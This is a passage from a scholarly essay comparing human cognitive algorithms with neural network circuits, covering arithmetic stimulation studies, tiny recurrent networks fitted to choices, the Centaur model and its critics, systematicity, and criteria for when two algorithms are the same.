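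These cases support dividing column addition into parts, which psychologists had already done on other grounds. Remembering that 7 and 8 make 15 seems to be a different operation from managing the columns and the carry, since either can fail while the other still works. But a lesion is a crude ablation that can damage many functions at once, and the patient may have found new ways to calculate before being tested.

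Surgeons sometimes operate on patients who are awake, and briefly and reversibly disrupt small areas of the cortex with electrical stimulation to find out which ones to spare. In *Balancing the two hemispheres in simple calculation*, Semenza, Salillas and colleagues tested nine patients with parietal tumours, four on the left side and five on the right. The patients solved single-digit additions and multiplications during four-second bursts of stimulation. Stimulation on either side caused mistakes, but stimulating any single site never affected both operations.

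The kind of mistake is more informative. Answering 64 to 8 × 7 suggests faulty retrieval, because 64 is in the eight times table. An answer like 83, which is in no table, doesn't suggest this. When surgeons stimulated the right side, an average of 72% of the wrong answers came from the tables, significantly more than the rest. When they stimulated the left side, only about half did, and most mistakes from outside the two numbers' tables were within 9 of the right answer. Semenza and colleagues conclude that the left parietal lobe retrieves candidate answers, the right one estimates the size of the answer, and exact calculation needs both at roughly the same time.

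If that is right, people have something like the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for rough size and one for exact information, and this would be the best evidence so far that they combine the two to produce an answer. But the evidence rests on 21 wrong products from right-sided stimulation and 11 from left-sided stimulation, and the comparison of near and distant misses on the left used only seven. For addition, the difference between the sides was smaller, with an average error of 1.7 on the right and 1.4 on the left.

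Stimulating a patch of cortex five millimetres across affects perhaps a million neurons or more, so it is closer to disabling a whole layer of a neural network than to patching a single attention head. Even the location of fact retrieval is disputed. An influential theory places it in the left angular gyrus, part of the parietal lobe, but *Probing Our Built-in Calculator*, a review of studies that stimulated the brain from outside the skull, found no support for this.

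### Fitting a small network to people's choices

Researchers can study the human algorithm indirectly, without examining the brain. They train a network to predict a person's choices, then analyze how the network makes those predictions. The difficulty is then determining whether the network works the way the person does.

*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) used networks that often had only one to four units. The tasks were simple games of chance in which the better option changes from time to time. After each choice, the network receives the choice and its outcome, updates its units and gives a probability for each option on the next trial. The tiny networks predicted choices better than standard psychological models with the same number of changing quantities, probably because the networks have many more adjustable weights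 and can learn their own rule for updating.

A network with one unit can be read from a graph. Suppose a monkey chooses between A and B, and let

L = log(probability of A / probability of B)

If the monkey chooses A 80% of the time, L is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Researchers plot how much L changes after each kind of outcome, for every starting value of L. Two standard theories predict different graphs. In reinforcement learning, the preference changes in proportion to the surprise, so an unexpected reward for B shifts it a lot. In Bayesian inference, a monkey that is confident in A treats one reward for B as luck and hardly changes its preference. Bayesian inference also predicts that a failure of A shifts the preference as much as a reward for B, whereas in reinforcement learning a failure of A only moves the monkey towards indifference. The network fitted to one monkey matched reinforcement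 learning on all these points.

A two-unit network also departed from the theory, in that an unrewarded option's value drifted towards the other option's value rather than zero. If A is worth 0.8 to the monkey and B 0.3, repeated failures of A lower its value to 0.3, which leaves the monkey indifferent. If the value drifted to zero instead, the monkey would come to prefer B. When Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a reinforcement-learning model, the model predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network did.

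People posed a practical problem. The networks needed between 500 and 3,000 choices from each individual before they beat the standard models, and the human datasets had only 150 to 200. The researchers therefore trained one large network on all the participants in a task, then trained a small network for each person to copy the large one's predictions for that person. They found effects that the standard models lack:

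| Task | People | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three options whose chances of reward switch | 1,010 | Each outcome changed the preference for all three options, by a different rule for the chosen one |
| Four options whose payoffs drift | 918 | A reward for one option sometimes lowered the value of the others |
| Two choices in a row, where the first usually but not always leads to the same second choice | 1,961 | The value of a rewarded choice moved towards a level that depended on whether the usual second choice had followed |

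Adding these effects to the standard models improved their predictions, so the effects are not just quirks of the networks. But the human results are less certain than the animal ones. Each person's network learned partly from other people's choices, which could make individuals look more alike than they are. Also, the networks that predicted people best had 5 to 20 units. The effects in the table come from networks with three or four changing quantities, which are easier to interpret but miss part of the behavior.

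The same graphs can correct a mistaken reading of behaviour. Earlier researchers trained a network to maximize reward in a two-stage task and concluded from its pattern of choices that it planned with a model of how the first choice leads to the second. Ji-An and colleagues trained such a network and found that its internal changes looked much more like Bayesian inference.

### Searching for a program

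A computer can search for a readable program instead of training a network that someone has to interpret. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues used a language model to write short programs that predict the next choice from earlier choices and rewards. Their system fitted each program's parameters to the data, scored its predictions, and returned the best programs to the language model to improve. In reward-learning tasks with people, rats and fruit flies, the best programs predicted choices better than the leading models researchers had written by hand.

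This means the hand-written models had missed regularities in how people learn from reward. A program's steps are also readable, so a psychologist can turn any line into a hypothesis. But the search selects programs only for accurate predictions, so their intermediate steps are no better tested than those of a fitted network, and they may reflect how the language model tends to write code.

### Centaur

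Marcel Binz and colleagues took the same approach with a model at the opposite extreme of size, Centaur (2025). They fine-tuned a large language model on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The model reads a description of the task and a participant's choices so far, then predicts the next choice. Richardson and colleagues report that it predicts behaviour on tasks outside its training better than models designed for those tasks.

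Critics Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested whether Centaur uses the task description by removing the instructions or replacing them with misleading ones, such as an order to give the same answer every time. Centaur often still fit the choices that people had made under the original instructions. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, attribute such results to regularities in the sequence of choices. For example, if people in some task repeat their last choice 80% of the time, a model can be right 80% of the time by always predicting a repeat, without any information about the task.

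The test with misleading instructions is a slightly unfair measure of how well Centaur predicts choices. The earlier choices in the text plainly ignore the new instruction, so the sensible prediction is that the next one will too. But the result seriously undermines the view that Centaur does the task as a person would, because a person given that instruction would follow it. The objection about fairness doesn't apply to the test without instructions. People can't do an experiment without knowing what to do, so a model that predicts equally well without that information must be getting its answers in another way.

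According to Richardson and colleagues, slight rewording causes the opposite failure by changing what the task means to people but not to the model. In tests that also measured how participants went about a task, Centaur behaved more like people than leading AI agents did, but researchers could still tell it apart from people. Training a model directly on such measures made it more human-like on the training tasks but hardly at all on new ones.

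### Does the algorithm belong to the people?

Researchers have good reason to think that people use the algorithm found in a tiny network fitted to their choices. Psychologists already fit models to people's choices and treat the best one as a theory of how those people choose. Tiny networks have fewer assumptions built in, so anyone who rejects the inference for them should also reject it for reinforcement learning models. Ji-An and colleagues also tested the method on simulated players whose algorithms they knew. The networks predicted the players' choices as well as the true algorithm did, and the best network had the same number of changing quantities.

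Large networks have done worse on a comparable test. Serre and Pavlick describe models that were trained on simulated orbits and predicted them accurately but failed on related physics problems, which suggests they had not learned Newton's laws. A network with two units can encode far fewer accidental regularities, which is a reason to trust its rule more than Centaur's.

The case against is that choices can't separate algorithms that lead to the same choices. Suppose someone values an option by keeping a running score v, and after each outcome r (1 for a reward, 0 for none) updates it to

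v + 0.2(r − v)

One person keeps a running score for an option and moves it a fifth of the way toward each outcome. Starting from 0, the outcomes 1, 0, 1 give scores of 0.2, 0.16 and 0.328. Another person keeps no score. Before each choice, they recall the past outcomes and weight the latest by 0.2, the one before by 0.16 and the first by 0.128, which gives 0.2 + 0 + 0.128 = 0.328. The two will always value the option equally, so a network fitted to their choices would be the same for both. A test on simulated players can't detect this problem, because it counts a network as correct if it predicts the right choices. As with the rival algorithms for XOR, the data fit both methods, but here nobody can swap the person's intermediate states to look for a difference.

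The second argument seems right about algorithms, but the fitted networks still have some value. If including a drift towards the other option improves predictions for one individual after another, then those individuals' preferences do change in that way, whatever the cause. This shows which past information affects the next choice, and rules out every algorithm that discards that information. It does not show whether a person stores a score or searches their memory, but response times might, because someone who recalls outcomes one at a time should slow down as the outcomes accumulate.

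Researchers can narrow the options further by giving networks human limits. In *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* (2025), networks learned the same task as human participants. Unrestricted networks found an optimal strategy that people don't use. The network that best reproduced people's responses had all the limits researchers had inferred from human behaviour, including a limited working memory and a bottleneck in how much it could process at once. This applies Pylyshyn's point about functional architecture to model-building, since a network that can do things people can't is likely to learn an algorithm that people couldn't run. The study also suggests that the strategies psychologists had treated as distinct may be regions of a continuum, and that people and networks move along it as their limits and the task change.

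## Could comparing circuits replace inference from complexity profiles?

Both serial and parallel processes can produce response times that fall on a straight line. *A Theoretical Study of Process Dependence for Critical Statistics* (2018) notes that some researchers still take such a line to rule out every parallel model. Researchers can often tell these processes apart in a neural network by examining its internal workings, so perhaps they could compare networks with people without using complexity profiles.

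### The case for replacement

In Sternberg's task, a record of the intermediate states would distinguish a serial scan from a parallel process with a fixed capacity. With six digits to check and an average of 38 milliseconds per comparison, both will have finished about three comparisons after 114 milliseconds. The serial scan will have checked the first three digits in order and be working only on the fourth, while the parallel process may have finished any three and will still be working on all the others. *A Theoretical Study of Process Dependence for Standard Two-Process Serial Models* (2017) makes the related point that, in some experiments, serial and parallel models are easier to tell apart when theorists describe each item as a set of features instead of a single unit.

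If two algorithms have the same complexity profile but pass through different states, swapping a state may also show which one a network runs. Beckmann and Queloz note that nobody can intervene this precisely on a person.

In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar compare this approach to a change in psychology around 1960. Behaviourists had tried to explain what people do using only stimuli and responses, and cognitive psychologists replaced their accounts with theories of mental representations and processes. Much early work on explaining neural networks was behaviourist in this sense, such as measuring which parts of an image most affected the network's output. But Davies and Khakzar call the two kinds of explanation complementary, and cognitive psychologists still had to test their theories mostly on behaviour.

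### Symbols and behaviour

The best argument for comparing circuits instead is that behaviour has been a poor guide in one long dispute. Many cognitive scientists believed that people think with symbols, separate units that rules combine into structures. On this view, "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contain the same three symbols in different positions, which explains why anyone who understands one sentence understands the other. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks gave no such explanation.

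*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* considers three behaviours that researchers had treated as signs of symbols: combining familiar parts in new ways, producing sentences nobody has produced before, and learning a rule from a few examples. Neural networks now do all three. For instance, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure absent from its training data. The paper concludes that these behaviours no longer show that people run symbolic algorithms, and that anyone who thinks they do needs new evidence. It keeps a role for symbols at Marr's computational level, since networks behave this way after training on language, code and other data that symbolic systems produced.

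In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) object that the dispute was never only about behaviour. They imagine a language with four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where R is some relation. A mind could store the four as a list and behave perfectly, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker has all four sentences and never just three. They also tested a small network that its developers had offered as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The network had to work out the meanings of invented words from examples. Out of 100 randomly generated test phrases, it got 51 right under every pairing of words and meanings, and 25 wrong under every pairing. The point about explanation also applies to large language models, though these failures don't carry over to them.

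That point also limits the conclusion of "Whither symbols". If a network that behaves symbolically turns out to contain symbols, its behaviour is no counterexample to the old inference. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for such symbols in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They represented an input as a set of pairs, such as "doctor" with "subject", and used one equation to turn the pairs into a list of numbers. When they replaced the list a network had computed with this one, the network's behaviour hardly changed. When they edited the pairs to move "clever" from the subject to the object of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". They found such structure in seven language models, and in one of them studied arithmetic, logic, code and language in detail.

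McCoy and colleagues have good evidence about how the networks represent their inputs, but less about the steps that follow. Their evidence still bears on a question that behaviour could not decide, as those who favour replacing inference from complexity profiles would expect.

### The case against

Circuit comparison would work best as a replacement for complexity profiles when both systems are networks, because researchers can inspect the internals of both. Comparing a network with people requires knowing the algorithm people use, and the evidence for that is still mostly behavioural. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) argues that scientists can discover the brain's computational architecture only by examining brains, not from behavioural benchmarks alone. If that is right, it counts against complexity profiles too. But researchers can't yet read the steps of a calculation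 from a brain, so giving up profiles now would discard much of the evidence about people without replacing it.

A circuit also covers a narrow task in a particular network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without first working out what it is. Researchers make variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, then check whether the network's internal states are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is 0 if its own variants are always closer and 1 if there is no difference. On the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", pairs of models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 across the two families. Anyone comparing a network's algorithm with a reader's would have to specify the network.

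Circuits can also be poor at explaining a model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested four circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small, including the one that Wang and colleagues had traced by hand. The circuits chose the same name as the model on at least 97.3% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Adding attention heads at 63 combinations of head and position to the hand-traced circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, with almost no loss elsewhere, so the original circuit had left out much of what causes the model's errors. This matters because mistakes are among the best evidence about human algorithms, as the work on children's subtraction showed.

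Researchers can still learn more from behaviour. In *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) measured how people and AI agents approached a range of tasks, as well as how well they performed. Given one person and one agent, a classifier using the process measures would rank them correctly about 88% of the time on average, and it could tell them apart even when they performed equally well. Such measures can show that two processes differ, but they don't identify the step where they diverge.

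### A circuit as a hypothesis

A more modest proposal is to use circuits to suggest what people might be doing, then test this on people. "Whither symbols" recommends treating the internal mechanisms of a successful model as serious hypotheses about human mental processes, and comparing the model with people on errors and reaction times as well as accuracy. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that circuit studies can reveal causes, but that a fuller understanding also requires careful analysis of behaviour.

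This avoids the need for a human circuit, but it requires an extra assumption. A circuit specifies which states lead to which, but not how long a person would take over each step. To predict response times, a psychologist has to assume which steps a person would do one after another and which would take longer on some problems. If the prediction fails, either the algorithm or that assumption could be wrong. Zhang's results also suggest checking that a circuit reproduces the model's own mistakes before using it to predict people's mistakes.

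### An illustration with two-digit sums

The following example uses invented figures to compare the column method with the parallel method that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The parallel method combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit.

The sums 41 + 54 and 36 + 59 both make 95, but only the second needs a carry. If a person adding column by column takes 600 milliseconds for each column and 300 for a carry, they will take 1,200 milliseconds for the first sum and 1,500 for the second. A person using the parallel method estimates the total and finds the last digit at the same time, then picks the number nearest the estimate that ends in that digit. No step depends on a carry, so the two sums should take equally long.

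The two methods also lead to different mistakes. Someone adding in columns might forget the carry in 36 + 59 and get 85, or add an unneeded carry in 41 + 54 and get 105. In the parallel method, the answer is wrong by ten whenever the estimate is off by more than five. If the estimates are normally distributed around the right total, with a standard deviation of 3% of that total, the standard deviation for both sums is 2.85. About 4% of answers to each sum will then be 85, and another 4% will be 105. Such mistakes should almost vanish for totals near 45, where an error of five would be nearly four standard deviations.

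| | Columns and carry | Estimate plus last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time for 36 + 59 | 300 ms | None |
| Errors of ten on 36 + 59 | 85 | 85 and 105 equally |
| Errors of ten on 41 + 54 | 105 | 85 and 105 equally |
| Errors of ten increase with | Mistakes over carrying | Size of the total |

Small mistakes in the last digit are less useful for telling the two methods apart. Someone who thinks that 6 and 9 make 14 will answer 94 with columns, and someone using the parallel method who gets 4 as the last digit will usually answer 94 too.

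The comparison of times is flawed because people recall 1 + 4 faster than 6 + 9, so a difference between the two sums could come from memory rather than carrying. A better experiment would raise the ones total by one at a time, from 33 + 54 to 37 + 54. Slower recall should make the times rise gradually under either method. Only the column method predicts a jump between 35 + 54 and 36 + 54, where the carry begins.

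People tend to take longer when a written sum needs a carry, which suggests they usually add column by column. The circuit might still offer a clue to how they add in a hurry. If people fall back on an estimate when they have too little time to carry, a tight deadline should reduce that extra time and produce some answers that are ten too high on sums like 36 + 59, which forgetting a carry can't explain.

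### When profiles and circuits disagree

Comparing both profiles and circuits can give four results. For a person, "circuit" here means the sequence of steps that the best available evidence supports.

| | Steps match | Steps differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Profiles match** | Good evidence for a shared algorithm | Different algorithms find the same problems hard |
| **Profiles differ** | Possibly one algorithm on two architectures | Good evidence for different algorithms |

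When a network's circuit matches the human steps and its complexity profile matches the human one, the strength of the evidence depends on how psychologists identified those steps. If they inferred the steps from the same response times that make up the profile, the two matches count as one piece of evidence. Inferring the steps from errors or brain recordings would make the circuit match more independent.

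Critics of the token-count studies expect the two systems to have matching complexity profiles but use different steps. Such a result is more informative about the task than about either system's algorithm.

The opposite result is the most likely to mislead. A transformer might add the ones in its first ten layers, work out the carry in the next ten and add the tens in the ten after that. It uses as many layers to compute a carry of 0 on 41 + 54 as a carry of 1 on 36 + 59, so both sums take the same time. A person who skips the carry when there isn't one is faster on 41 + 54. The network and the person go through the same states on 36 + 59, but only the person can leave out a step, because the network's functional architecture runs every layer on every input.

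One way to recognise such a case is to compare profiles across tasks. A transformer's single-token answers take the same number of layers for sums, names and capitals, so the flat profile can't show how it does any of them. If a system had a flat profile on sums and a rising one on everything else, the flat profile would more likely be due to how it adds.

When both the complexity profiles and the steps differ, researchers can be fairly confident that the algorithms differ too, at least on that task and provided they have not averaged over people who use different methods.

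### How fine must the match be?

All four results depend on what counts as the same step. The loosest standard is weak equivalence. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes a radical form of functionalism in AI that treated weak equivalence as enough to explain the mind, which would mean that a pocket calculator explains mental arithmetic.

Pylyshyn's strong equivalence is at the other end. Richardson and colleagues call it neither attainable nor desirable for AI, partly because different ways of realising intelligence have value of their own. Their alternative asks whether two systems share seven features of a process:

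- making attempts and revising them;
- returning to the same work over time;
- tolerating uncertainty;
- responding to the material;
- judging which problems are worth solving;
- answering to other people;
- being changed by the work.

To measure these features, they propose "process audits", which give people and machines the same tasks and score how they go about them. One audit presents a problem with too little information to determine a single answer and scores whether the solver notices. Another introduces new information halfway through and scores whether the solver changes its approach. The standard can apply to very different systems. Richardson and colleagues say that a honeybee swarm choosing a nest site goes through the same cycle of trial, resistance and revision as a human problem-solver.

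The audits could be useful for studying a week of research or the writing of an essay, but they are unsuitable for 36 + 59, which most adults solve without revising anything or consulting anyone. The audits also rely on behaviour, so adopting this standard would replace one behavioural measure with another rather than with inference from circuits.

A standard can also describe the network in too much detail. According to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network could implement a symbolic system, but thought its internal states would then be "irrelevant for psychological theory". On this view, which neurons store the carried digit in an addition would matter no more than which transistors store it in a calculator.

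Computer scientists have not agreed on a standard either. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise definition could capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The usual version divides and keeps the remainder. For 48 and 18, 48 ÷ 18 leaves 12, 18 ÷ 12 leaves 6, and 12 ÷ 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, which takes four subtractions here. For 1,000 and 1, the usual version takes one division, while Euclid's takes 999 subtractions.

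The two versions have very different complexity profiles, so Pylyshyn's criterion would count them as different algorithms, but most mathematicians would call both Euclid's algorithm. The two can even become the same program on a simple enough machine. For example, a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of marks would most naturally divide by subtracting repeatedly.

Small changes to an algorithm can also add up to a different algorithm. Someone sorting 64 exam papers might divide them into piles of four, sort each pile by inserting one paper at a time in its place, then merge the piles in pairs until one is left. Using piles of eight hardly seems like a different algorithm. But starting with piles of one leaves only the merging, which is mergesort, and starting with a single pile of 64 leaves only the inserting, which is insertion sort. Computer scientists treat these as two different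 algorithms, although no single doubling of the pile size seems to turn one into the other.

Some researchers have proposed definitions anyway. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines two programs as expressing the same algorithm if they have the same execution traces, or records of the steps they go through. A later paper, also called *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), uses a metric, or measure of distance. These definitions may be useful, but researchers still have to decide what a trace should record or which differences should count.

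Blass and colleagues think that whether two programs count as the same depends on what the comparison is for. A programmer may count them as different on a phone, where one needs too much memory, and as the same on a larger computer. As with the clock and the pizza, evidence can still help answer the question once researchers have fixed the level of detail. "Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations" describes networks built to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, using four algorithms that sort the list and two that count its items. On the scale from 0 to 1, different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 with each other on average, and only 0.01 with the counting ones. A researcher could reasonably describe the six as two algorithms or as six, and the scores would support either description as long as she specified the level of detail.

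A description using digits and carries is detailed enough to explain why 36 + 54 takes longer than 35 + 54, but a psychologist studying how children learn that 6 and 9 make 15 would need a finer one.
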